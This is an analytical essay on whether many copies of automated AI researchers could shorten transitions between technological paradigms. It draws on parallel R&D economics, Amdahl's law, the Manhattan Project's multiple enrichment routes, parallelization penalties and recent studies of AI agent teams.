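# Would abundant AI researchers shorten the transitions between technological paradigms?

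## What a paradigm transition is and which of its stages researchers could speed up

A technological paradigm is a shared basic approach to a technical problem, within which engineers make most of their improvements. Early electronic computers ran on vacuum tubes, and for years engineers made the tubes smaller and more reliable. Then the industry replaced tubes with transistors, which are solid-state switches, and engineers began improving those. The approach that replaces a paradigm is called its successor, and the paradigm transition is the period from the first work on the successor to its use in place of the old approach. These transitions often last many years. Artificial intelligence might shorten them, because a company that owns an AI system able to do research can run many copies of it.

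### Paradigms and S-curves

In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi borrowed the word "paradigm" from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who had applied it to science twenty years earlier. Kuhn thought that a science alternates between long calm periods and revolutions. In the calm periods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the paradigm supplies both the puzzles scientists work on and the tools they use. As results that do not fit the paradigm accumulate, scientists lose confidence in it, and a rival may replace it. In Kuhn's view, scientists do not seek such a change unless the problems become severe.

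Dosi's version concerns practice more than theory. Dosi and Yu (2018), in *Capabilities Accumulation and Development*, describe a paradigm as a body of practice, often with a notion of what the product should look like, and an understanding largely shared by professionals in the field. Paradigms in this sense are fairly small in scale. Semiconductors are one and the internal combustion engine is another, while electricity as a whole is a constellation of them. A paradigm also includes standards for judging what counts as better. Engineers who worked on tubes worried about heat loss, the vacuum, size and reliability. Once solid-state parts arrived, heat loss mattered less and miniaturization mattered far more. A successor can therefore look poor by the old standards when somebody has to decide whether to back it.

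Dosi and Yu call every advance along an established path "normal" progress, however large or fast it is, and reserve "radical" for innovations that come with a change of paradigm. By this definition, a laboratory could add ten thousand researchers, make rapid progress, and be no closer to a new paradigm. They concede that the boundary sometimes blurs, for example when established knowledge mixes with knowledge from a new source. Drugs and biotechnology may be such a case, and nobody can date that transition to a particular year.

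Progress within a paradigm tends to follow an S-curve. It is slow while people learn how to make the approach work at all, then fast, then slow again as the approach nears its limits. Several S-curves in a row can add up to a long steady trend. Suppose three successive paradigms each raise performance a hundredfold in twenty years, with each starting from the level where the last one stalled. After sixty years performance has risen a millionfold, or about 26 percent a year, and on a logarithmic chart the three curves together look roughly like one straight line. If progress also stalls for five years between each paradigm and the next, the same millionfold gain takes seventy years, and the average rate drops to about 22 percent a year.

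Computing is the usual real example. The inventor Ray Kurzweil counts Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on integrated circuits, as the fifth paradigm in a series that began with electromechanical calculators. In his telling, engineers kept shrinking the vacuum tube until they could not make it any smaller and still keep the vacuum. The computer industry then turned to the transistor, which radios and other small products already used. His series includes only successors that arrived, so it is weak evidence that a successor will always be ready when a field needs one.

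### The claim, and the researchers in it

This report tests the claim that copies of an automated researcher could find the next paradigm early through parallel search, which means pursuing all the rival approaches at once. The argument is that skilled researchers are scarce and most of them work on the approach that gives the best results now, so the alternatives are postponed or left to a few enthusiasts. If research labor became abundant, every alternative could have a full team this year. The field would then learn which one works in the time it takes to try a single approach, instead of the time it takes to try them all in sequence.

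Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on March 2024 interviews in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies were asked to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. One of the five expected a paradigm shift within three to ten years, on the scale of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and thought abundant labor would greatly speed up the exploratory work. Most of the five said that the time experiments take to run was the main limit on progress.

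An automated researcher is an AI system that does the work of a human researcher and can run in many copies. Its contribution depends on the number of copies and the speed and quality of each. People often multiply these together into a single quantity of "labor" (the imaginary company above has 900 times as much as before), but the same quantity can take very different amounts of time to finish a task. If a derivation needs a year of human thought and each step rests on the one before, nine hundred copies at human speed still need a year. Thirty copies at thirty times human speed are also a 900-fold increase, but one of them could finish the derivation in twelve days while the other twenty-nine had nothing to do. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related point that if research inputs start to grow extremely fast, the means of dividing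 the work may matter much more than before.

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained it can then run a very large number of copies. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought estimated that a leading system of that time could probably run as hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected many millions within a few years. But if a copy has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought expects this thinking time to fall soon after such systems appear.

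Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, treat the number, speed and quality of researchers separately. They imagine an AI company with the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, each as good as the best humans in the field and working 50 times as fast as a human. (The factor of 50 already includes a factor of three for working around the clock.) They note that copies could each match any individual human and still do worse than a group of humans, because the copies think too much alike and miss the best ideas. They assume that somebody has solved this problem. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the claim about successors depends on the assumption much more, because a parallel search by copies that all have the same idea will pursue only one approach.

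### Three meanings of "shorten"

A "shorter transition" can mean more than one thing, and a timeline helps separate the meanings. Suppose an old paradigm stalls in year 20. Work on its successor began in year 10, and the successor is ready for use in year 25. The field then has five slow years, from year 20 to year 25.

More researchers might identify the successor earlier. Suppose work on it begins in year 5 but every later step happens on its original date. Products then improve no sooner, and the transition, as defined at the start, takes twenty years instead of fifteen. Chipmakers, for example, knew of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, for about three decades before they used it.

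A faster transition could also mean that the successor is usable earlier, in year 22 instead of year 25. Most people would want this kind of speedup, but an earlier discovery leads to it only if the later work is also done earlier.

Alternatively, the slow period between the two curves might be shorter. In the example, a successor that is usable in year 22 cuts this period from five years to two. One that is usable in year 18 eliminates it, so developing the successor even faster gains nothing on this measure. The length of the slow period also depends on the old curve. If the old paradigm stalls in year 15, a successor that arrives in year 22 leaves seven slow years, even though it arrives three years earlier than it otherwise would have.

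### The stages and how they add up

The time that a transition takes is a sum:

transition time = finding + choosing + developing + tooling and financing + qualifying

Finding means coming up with candidates. Much of it is reading, thinking and small trials, the kind of work extra researchers can most obviously do. It is less clear whether they would look in the right places. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, describe learning as "local", meaning people tend to explore close to the techniques they already use.

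Choosing means deciding which candidate gets serious effort. Better analysis helps up to a point, but Kuhn held that no rules exist for weighing one paradigm's solved puzzles against another's, and the changing standards in electronics show why engineers can face the same difficulty. The choice also depends on money and institutions. The STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* summarizes Dosi's view that technical progress comes from both technical and economic interactions. Automated researchers could settle on a candidate in a week and still have to persuade investors and customers.

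Development turns a principle into a working technology. *The structure of invention* (2007) describes this as a recursive process. The principle needs working parts and supporting technologies, which raise problems of their own, and solving those may raise further problems. This continues until each problem is one that people can physically deal with. How much a large workforce can help depends on how these problems depend on one another. Separate teams can work at the same time on problems that are already known, but not on those that will appear only after an earlier one is solved. Some problems can also be solved only by experiment.

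The tooling and financing stage covers machines, factories, suppliers and the money for them. Its length varies greatly with the kind of technology. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates about three months to train a new leading AI system, many months to bring new technology into chip factories and produce a stock of new chips, and years to build new factories. It adds that these lags might shrink as AI speeds up technological development. A successor that is purely software needs no new factory, though it may still need a lot of computing power.

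Qualifying a product means showing that people can depend on it to work. This can involve endurance tests, and a thousand-hour test takes a thousand hours no matter who designs it.

The stages can overlap. For example, a company may order machines while its engineers are still developing the process. The sum should therefore count only the time on the critical path, the chain of steps that must happen in order and that sets the shortest possible duration.

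### Amdahl's formula

A result from computer design gives the effect of speeding up only some of the stages. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the hope that engineers could make computers vastly faster by connecting many processors. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed went to data housekeeping, and this work seemed to be sequential. Even if a special-purpose machine cut the share by half or somewhat more, Amdahl reckoned, the housekeeping alone would limit the total gain to a factor of five to seven. His paper contains no equations. The formula that now bears his name came later, and Saylor Academy, a provider of online courses, gives it in this form:

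speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that can be sped up, and s is the factor by which that work speeds up. If the original time is 1, the rest of the work still takes 1 − p, and the faster work now takes p/s. Dividing the original time by the new total gives the overall speed-up. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). For example, if the work that can be sped up takes 95 percent of the original time, the whole job can never go more than 20 times faster.

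If a transition takes twelve years, three of them spent on search (finding and choosing), and automated researchers make search 100 times faster, then p is 0.25 and s is 100. The years in the table are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

| Stage | Years at first | Search 100 times faster | Development also 4 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and choosing | 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
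| Developing | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Tooling and financing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qualifying | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 9.03 | 6.03 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.33 | 1.99 |

After the hundredfold gain in search, about nine years remain, and even an infinite number of researchers could not bring the total below nine if the other stages stayed the same. A fourfold gain in development saves three years, about as much as the hundredfold gain in search. If search instead took nine of the twelve years, the same hundredfold gain would leave only about three. The effect of abundant researchers therefore depends largely on an empirical question: how much of a given transition people spend looking for the successor and how much they spend getting it to work.

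The formula treats the stages as independent, but decisions in one stage can change how long another takes. A wider search might find a successor that existing factories can make, which would save years of tooling, while a hasty choice could send development into a dead end. The formula also assumes a fixed amount of work, but people with plenty of labor tend to take on more. A field that used to examine five candidates might examine five hundred and find a better successor without completing the transition any sooner.

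One main objection is that most of a transition is spent waiting for experiments, factories, capital and tests, which extra researchers can do little to speed up. The other is that researchers, including automated ones, mostly improve the approach they already know, so a much larger workforce might prolong the old paradigm rather than find its successor.

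## How betting on many approaches at once brings the first success forward

Both objections would matter less if a wide search saved enough time, and a simple probability gives an idea of how much it could save. Suppose a field has a long list of possible successors, each with a 1 percent chance of working, and the success of one has no bearing on the success of another. A team that picks one of them will almost certainly fail. If N teams pick N different ones, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single approach works. The chance of at least one success is therefore

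1 − (1 − p)^N

If each team has a 1 percent chance of success (p = 0.01), the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent with 100 teams and 99.996 percent with 1,000 teams.

The effect on time is just as large. If each trial takes two years, a single team working through the list needs 200 years on average to reach a success. A hundred teams, starting on a hundred new approaches every two years, need 3.2 years on average, and a thousand teams need barely more than two, even though the researchers are no more capable than before. Ten thousand teams would also need two years, because one trial takes that long.

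How much the extra teams add depends on p, the chance that each approach succeeds. Funders often back several approaches to an important problem, and rival companies back different ones without coordinating, so a fair comparison starts from perhaps five teams instead of one. If each approach has a 40 percent chance, at least one of five teams will succeed 92 percent of the time, and five hundred teams can hardly improve on that. If each has a 1 percent chance, going from five teams to five hundred raises the chance of at least one success from 5 percent to 99 percent. Abundant researchers therefore help most in a field with hundreds of distinct ideas that are each unlikely to work.

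*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), a review by the economist F. M. Scherer, gives several examples of such searches. In 1934 the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon, and took five of them further. A pioneer of drug design went through 367 molecules before finding a promising one to stop the body from rejecting transplanted organs. These trials were small, though, and a trial of a new paradigm may need years of work before anyone can call it a failure.

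### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The formula treats every approach as a success or a failure. In practice, a poor choice often works eventually but takes longer and costs more. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, analyzed this situation in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance is large, when nobody knows which alternative is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

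In a worked example that Nelson published in 1961 and Scherer retells, the Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs to choose from. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good, but nobody can tell whether it is until somebody has built and flown a prototype, which takes 20 months and $10 million. A good design then needs another 20 months and $50 million, while a poor one needs another 50 months and $100 million.

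If the Air Force builds N prototypes at once, it is stuck with a poor design only when all N are poor, which happens with probability 0.6^N. Any design takes at least 40 months in all, and a poor one takes 30 months more. The expected time in months is

40 + 30 × 0.6^N

and the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10N + 50 + 50 × 0.6^N.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected months | Expected cost ($ millions) |
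|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 88.0 |
| 3 | 46.5 | 90.8 |
| 5 | 42.3 | 103.9 |
| 10 | 40.2 | 150.3 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 1,050.0 |

In Nelson's example, two prototypes are faster than one, and also cheaper, because the second costs $10 million and saves an expected $12 million in later development. He then supposed that the Air Force would pay $1 million for each month saved, which makes three prototypes the best number. He thought people who see duplicated research as waste should be more careful.

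Very cheap researchers would make it worthwhile to build far more than three, but the time would never drop below 40 months. A wrong choice costs 18 months on average when there is only one prototype (a 60 percent chance of losing 30 months). Parallel search removes those 18 months and leaves the 40 that even a good design needs, so it can make the project at most 1.45 times faster. The limit is higher where mistakes are more expensive. If a poor design needed 200 months after the prototype instead of 50, one path would take 148 months on average, and a wide search could make the project 3.7 times faster. What a field stands to gain from parallel search is the time it now loses to wrong choices. (Whether a larger workforce could also shorten the 40 months is a matter of how well people can divide the development work.)

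Parallel projects also help a field choose between approaches. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, point out that pursuing several approaches gives a manager better information for the eventual decision and keeps options open. This matters particularly for paradigms, because a new one can look poor by the old one's standards. If a field has the resources to build both, it can compare working versions.

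### Trying approaches in turn

Scherer's main objection to Nelson's example is that it leaves out an obvious alternative, in which the Air Force builds one prototype and tries another only if the first design turns out to be poor. Trying up to three prototypes in turn has an expected cost of $80.4 million, less than building any number at once, but the expected time is 65.7 months. Building all three at once costs about $10 million more and saves 19 months. Whether the Air Force should pay the extra depends on what the fighter would be worth to it during those months.

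The in-turn strategy is even slower than sticking with the first design, good or bad, which takes 58 months. Dropping a poor design means spending 20 months on a new prototype, and the new design has only a 40 percent chance of saving 30 months. An Air Force that has one team and wants to finish as soon as possible should therefore keep its first design. Fields that are short of researchers may stay with mediocre approaches for a similar reason, and in those fields more researchers would change which approaches people pursue as well as how fast they work.

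Mixing the two strategies is often best. Scherer calculated the most profitable plans for a search in which each trial takes a year, costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success. A success earns $25,000 a year until year 25.

| Years over which the trials are spread | Trials if none succeeds early | Chance of success | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 174 | 83% | 1.42 |
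| 3 | 222 | 89% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 264 | 93% | 1.92 |

Spreading the trials over two years is substantially more profitable than running them all in the first, because an early success makes the remaining trials unnecessary. Extending them to a third or fourth year adds little. Waiting helps here only because it saves the cost of trials, so if automated researchers made trials nearly free, a field would run them all in the first year. This applies only where labor is most of the cost, since a trial that needs a lot of computing power would still be expensive.

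Another reason to wait is that people learn from failures. In an earlier analysis, Scherer found that the case for running projects one after another is stronger when finished projects improve the odds of later ones, though hurrying still costs more. If a field runs ten trials a year, each starting with a 1 percent chance of success, and each year's failures raise the next year's odds by half, the chance of at least one success after five years and fifty trials is 74 percent. Running a hundred trials in the first year gives only a 63 percent chance.

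Even so, this is a weak argument against abundance. The hundred teams have a 63 percent chance of finishing after one year, and if they fail, they can learn from a hundred failures and start again. But teams working at the same time cannot learn from each other's results until the year ends. The length of such a search is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each round, and extra teams reduce the number of rounds only if researchers learn about as much from a hundred failures at once as from ten failures a year for several years. It is hard to say in general how often this is true, but it is clearly false in some cases, such as when a fault becomes visible only after engineers have fixed another.

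Management researchers have studied the same choice. They use *selectionism* to mean running independent trials and picking the best afterward. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* describes a simulation that compares this approach with learning by trial and error. According to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), this line of work favors parallel trials when a project is very complex and when delay and learning are expensive compared with extra trials. Abundant labor makes the trials cheaper, which strengthens the case for running them in parallel.

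### The best of many attempts

Approaches that work can differ greatly in value. In the samples of innovations that Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth earned between 48 and 93 percent of the profits. A field therefore has good reason to keep trying other approaches after its first success, since a later one may be far better.

How much better the best attempt gets as attempts are added depends on how their quality varies. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of attempts fall within one of the mean.) The best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above, and the best of a million about 4.9. When the number of attempts, N, is large, the best attempt's distance above the mean grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 ln N.

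Searching widely helps far more when quality follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common. If the chance that an attempt exceeds quality x is proportional to 1/x^α, the quality of the best of N attempts grows roughly as N^(1/α). If α is 2, a hundred times as many attempts produce a best result about ten times as good.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) proves a general theorem that connects the best draw to the number of draws and the shape of the tail. The paper also builds on the observation that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. Twenty ingredients have about a million possible combinations, and forty have about a trillion. When the number of draws grows this fast, it can sustain exponential economic growth even if the tail is thin. A hundredfold increase in the number of attempts is modest by comparison, because each new ingredient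 doubles the number of combinations, so seven new ingredients multiply it by 128.

If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, trying many more of them improves the best one only modestly, but it can greatly shorten the wait for one that is good enough to displace the old paradigm. Suppose a successor has to be four standard deviations better than the average idea. About one idea in 32,000 is that good. A field that tries 100 ideas a year will wait more than 300 years for one on average, and a field that tries 10,000 a year will wait less than four.

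Scherer simulated uneven payoffs with a dartboard of 100 cells, each holding a prize. The prizes followed a lognormal distribution (their logarithms follow a bell curve), so most were small and a few were huge. Across 40 boards, the largest prize ranged from $58,010 to $1,065,124. Each throw represented a research project and hit a random cell, and a second hit on the same cell earned nothing. At $6,000 a throw, the best plan on average was 50 throws. A player with perfect aim would have made only 22, one for each prize worth more than the cost of a throw. When throws cost $4,000 or less, it paid to make at least 100.

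With 100 throws, about 36 were repeats. This matches the first formula, which puts the chance of hitting a particular cell at least once in 100 random throws at 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. A 95 percent chance of hitting the best cell takes about 300 random throws, while players who told each other where they had thrown could cover the whole board with 100. Automated researchers might be good at keeping such records, but this takes some coordination.

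### Several routes to the atomic bomb

The American atomic bomb program of the Second World War is the standard example of parallel search, and Nelson used it too. A bomb needed either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor can make. In the spring of 1942 the program had three serious ways to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Gaseous diffusion forced a uranium gas through a membrane with millions of tiny holes, the centrifuge spun the gas, and electromagnetic separation used large magnets. Making plutonium in a reactor was a fourth route to a bomb.

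James Conant, the president of Harvard University and a senior scientific adviser to the program, had to recommend which methods to back. In a letter that Lenfle quotes, Conant counted five that seemed equally promising, but expected that unforeseen delays might separate their production dates by six months or a year. He wrote that anyone who discarded some of them early "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously." If five methods finish at random times within a year, the first finishes on average four months before one picked blindly. According to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, Conant feared that Germany was working on a bomb and that even three months' delay might be fatal. Conant also admitted worrying that scientists whose method lost might complain in public.

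What later happened to the methods shows how little anyone could have predicted. The dates below come from the US Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010).

| Date | What the program's advisers and leaders thought |
|---|---|
| July 1941 | A British committee recommends gaseous diffusion and dismisses the others |
| Early 1942 | Electromagnetic separation looks like a short cut; gaseous diffusion loses priority because nobody can make the membrane |
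| May 1942 | No method is clearly ahead, so all four continue |
| November 1942 | Electromagnetic separation leads; the program cancels the centrifuge, whose parts keep failing |
| December 1942 | A review puts gaseous diffusion first and doubts electromagnetic separation |
| Late summer 1943 | Gaseous diffusion, still without a membrane, becomes a supplier to the electromagnetic plant |
| Mid-1944 | With both plants in trouble, the program adds thermal diffusion, a method it had passed over |

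Lenfle writes that the leaders treated the uranium enrichment methods as competitors until mid-1944, when they realized that they could combine them. By April 1945 they had settled on a sequence in which thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. The formula for independent trials leaves out the benefit of combining methods, because it counts a method that partly succeeds as a failure.

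The bomb's design went through a similar reversal. The laboratory at Los Alamos expected to use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another. As a backup, it kept a small group working on implosion, which crushes a plutonium core with explosives. In July 1944 its scientists concluded that the gun could never work with plutonium made in reactors, because the chain reaction would start too early. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, moved most of its resources to implosion within two weeks, and the team tested an implosion bomb a year later. Without the backup group, the team would have had much less earlier work to build on when it switched.

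The Manhattan Project is only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded. Nobody knows what would have happened if all the money had gone to one method. A concentrated effort might have produced the membrane sooner. Parallel search was also not the only reason the program moved fast. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, skipped the pilot plants and had factories designed while the research was still going on. This saved time but led to failures, and the first electromagnetic units broke down so badly that Groves shut them down in December 1943. Even with these shortcuts, more than two and a half years passed between President Roosevelt's approval of the full program and the first use of a bomb, and much of that time went to building plants and getting them to run. As in Nelson's example, backing several routes protected the program from a bad choice but did not remove the time needed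 for building.

The program also backed only a handful of routes. Lenfle reports that RAND's researchers concluded that extra trials lose value quickly after the third or fourth, which agrees with the fighter example, where a fifth prototype saves only about a month and a half. But when each approach has a 1 percent chance of success, the hundredth trial is still worth having. A rich government in 1942 could already get most of the benefit of parallel search for a few large and fairly promising projects.

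### Shared blind spots

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Scherer warns that they may not be when a single organization runs many projects but favors certain broad approaches, since more of its projects then try the same approach. Copies of one AI system are an extreme case because they all had the same training.

Let b be the probability that all the searchers share a blind spot, meaning a false belief or a missing idea that leads every one of them past the approaches that would work. If they have one, their number makes no difference. If they do not, the original formula applies. The chance of success becomes

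(1 − b) × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

which can never exceed 1 − b. With b at 0.3 and p at 0.01, a hundred searchers succeed 44 percent of the time, a thousand succeed 70 percent of the time, and a million do no better than a thousand.

A blind spot can cause a long delay. Suppose that a round of trials takes two years, and that if there is a blind spot, twenty years pass before somebody outside the group exposes it. A very large search then takes two years without a blind spot and twenty-two with one. If b, the chance of a blind spot, is 0.3, the average is eight years. Adding more copies would not reduce that average, but cutting b to 0.1 would reduce it to four years.

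Adding a second AI system can help where adding copies of the first cannot, because the second may find a solution that every copy of the first would miss. Suppose each system has a 30 percent chance of having a blind spot that hides the solution from all its copies. If the blind spots are independent, both systems miss the solution only 9 percent of the time, so dividing a thousand searchers equally between them raises the chance of success from 70 percent to 91 percent. Real systems that learn from much the same text probably share some blind spots, so the gain would be smaller. Human researchers share blind spots too, partly because a paradigm gives them common standards for what counts as better.

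Even partial similarity between attempts greatly reduces the benefit of making many of them. In the bell curve example, suppose the quality of any two attempts has a correlation of 0.75, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always match. The best attempt's expected advantage over the average is then multiplied by the square root of 1 − 0.75, which is one half. The best of ten thousand attempts would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, the same as the best of 23 independent ones. Researchers have begun to measure how alike AI agents' ideas are, and the claim about successors may depend more on that similarity than on the number of copies.

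Thermal diffusion, the method the bomb program added in 1944, is a good example of what an independent searcher can contribute. The British committee had dismissed it in 1941, and in 1942 Conant and Vannevar Bush, who led the government's wartime research office, decided it would take too long. But the physicist Philip Abelson was developing it for the US Navy, which Roosevelt had kept out of the bomb program. When Oppenheimer wrote to Groves about the Navy's work in April 1944, Groves was not up to date on it, and Abelson was already building a plant.

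## How far research can be divided among many workers

In Nelson's fighter example, even a good design takes 40 months, and a larger workforce could shorten that time only by dividing the work. The same is true of most successor paradigms. Once a field has chosen a successor, thousands of researchers have to work on it, and they may duplicate each other's results, wait for each other, or produce parts that do not fit together.

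Economists usually put this into their growth models as an exponent:

rate of progress = A × N^λ

N is the number of researchers working at the same time, and A stands for everything else, including how hard the remaining ideas are to find. The exponent λ measures how well the work divides. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 41 percent faster, so each of them gets less done. This loss is the parallelization penalty, which economists also call "stepping on toes".

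The penalty grows with the size of the increase:

| λ | Progress with 100 times the researchers | Output per researcher | Progress with 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times as fast | 4% of before | 16 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 10 times as fast | 10% of before | 100 times as fast |
| 0.7 | 25 times as fast | 25% of before | 631 times as fast |

If developing a successor takes ten years today, a workforce 100 times larger would take two and a half years at the lowest of these values, one year at the middle value and about five months at the highest.

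### What people assume about λ

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a λ of 0.6 for research on AI software. Their equation is slightly longer, because this research needs computing power for experiments as well as labor:

dS/dt = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of AI software, and dS/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is research labor, C is experiment compute, and a is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Davidson and Houlden give labor and compute equal weight, so α is 0.5. If compute stays the same, the exponent on the number of researchers is λ × α, or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and a hundredfold rise in researchers makes software progress only about four times as fast.

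They apply the model to the same imaginary company as in Forethought's interviews, with 30 AI copies of each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast makes it 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast, because speed adds no researchers and so the parallelization penalty does not apply. Together the two changes make progress 15 times as fast. Progress would be less than 8 times as fast if the whole 900-fold increase in labor came from extra copies, and 30 times as fast if it all came from speed. A few very fast researchers could therefore shorten a transition more than many slow ones.

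Davidson and Houlden write that they know of no good evidence for the value of λ. In their simulations, the combined exponent, λ × α, ranges from 0.15 to 0.6, so a hundredfold rise in researchers could make progress 2 to 16 times as fast. If α stays at 0.5, the top of that range implies a λ of 1.2, which means no penalty.

Davidson and Houlden cite Epoch AI data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the research population. This figure combines two effects, because as the field grew, researchers got in each other's way more and the remaining ideas became harder to find. In a simple version of the model without compute, data from steady growth determine only the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 0.35 with a β of 0.25 fits the 1.4 exactly as well as a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5. For a sudden hundredfold increase in researchers, the first pair predicts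 progress 5 times as fast and the second 25 times. No field has ever gained researchers that suddenly, so it is hard to tell from past data which pair is right.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

If λ is above zero, the formula implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. At a λ of 0.5, a thousandfold speed-up takes a million times as many people. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues against extending the formula that far. He gives the example of a team trying to help a factory make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

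Trammell therefore adds a second input, which he calls parallelization technology. It consists of the means of dividing research, carrying it out, coordinating it and putting the results back together. An accurate simulator of the production line would be an example, because it lets engineers test many changes at once. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is another. His rule is

effective research input = the smaller of raw research input and parallelization technology

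Suppose a field has 100 researchers, a λ of 0.5, and tools that can keep at most 10,000 people usefully busy. If the workforce grows to 10,000, progress becomes ten times as fast under both the simple formula and Trammell's rule. If it grows to a million, progress becomes a hundred times as fast under the simple formula but only ten times as fast under Trammell's rule, because the other 990,000 researchers add nothing until somebody improves the tools.

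One reason for such a ceiling is serial depth. Training an AI system involves many computations that have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at the same time, but they do not necessarily shorten any single experiment. Shortening one requires better technology, such as faster chips. A laboratory also could not avoid the waiting by trying everything at once. Trammell points out that a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings. With today's technology, storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to use the results of one experiment to choose the next.

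The other reason is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work, cover the promising directions, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Automated researchers have an advantage because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can easily exchange code and experiment records. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number that can work together, but he adds that this number will still have a limit and that raising the limit is itself a research problem.

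Trammell's main concern is whether AI research could speed itself up without limit. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research, along with 5 percent automation in other sectors, leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth that would become infinite in a finite time. According to Trammell, economists and AI forecasters had so far left parallelization technology out of their models entirely.

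He distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research input, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating. Nobody has measured which case applies.

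Trammell still expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly, and thinks it will probably produce a technological explosion. He judges that parallelization technology has historically kept up well enough that a shortage of research inputs usually limited progress more. This suggests that many fields could absorb at least some extra labor immediately. Automation would also help in ways other than adding researchers. AI researchers would presumably not leave to found rival companies, and each one could become more capable, for example by quickly improving in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (2026), a study comparing the taste of AI systems with that of human experts, supports this. When its estimate of how fast taste improves replaces a slower one in a forecasting model called the AI Futures Model, the share of simulations in which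 better taste alone keeps progress accelerating rises from 51 to 88 percent.

A paradigm transition needs only a temporary burst of progress, so the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once matters more while the field is developing the successor than in the long run. That limit may well be low during the transition. In an established paradigm, people have had years to agree on tests, write shared software and divide the product into parts that separate teams can improve. A new approach has little of this at first, and it may be able to use only a small group until that groundwork is in place.

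### Small teams of AI agents

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The studies so far are much smaller, but several from 2026 compare single agents with teams. Most of these use a form of autoresearch, a loop in which an agent proposes a change to a program, tests it, and keeps it if the score improves.

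Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested a Meta system on 30 past machine-learning competitions. The score is the percentile the system's entry would have reached among the human competitors. Each AI worker had its own GPU, a chip used to train AI models. In the main version, the workers shared a growing collection of solutions. Whenever a worker became free, the system gave it one of the better solutions to modify, or occasionally two to combine. In another version, eight workers started each attempt from scratch, without access to each other's attempts, and only the best result counted.

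| Setup | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight workers, not sharing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Four workers, sharing | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight workers, sharing | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

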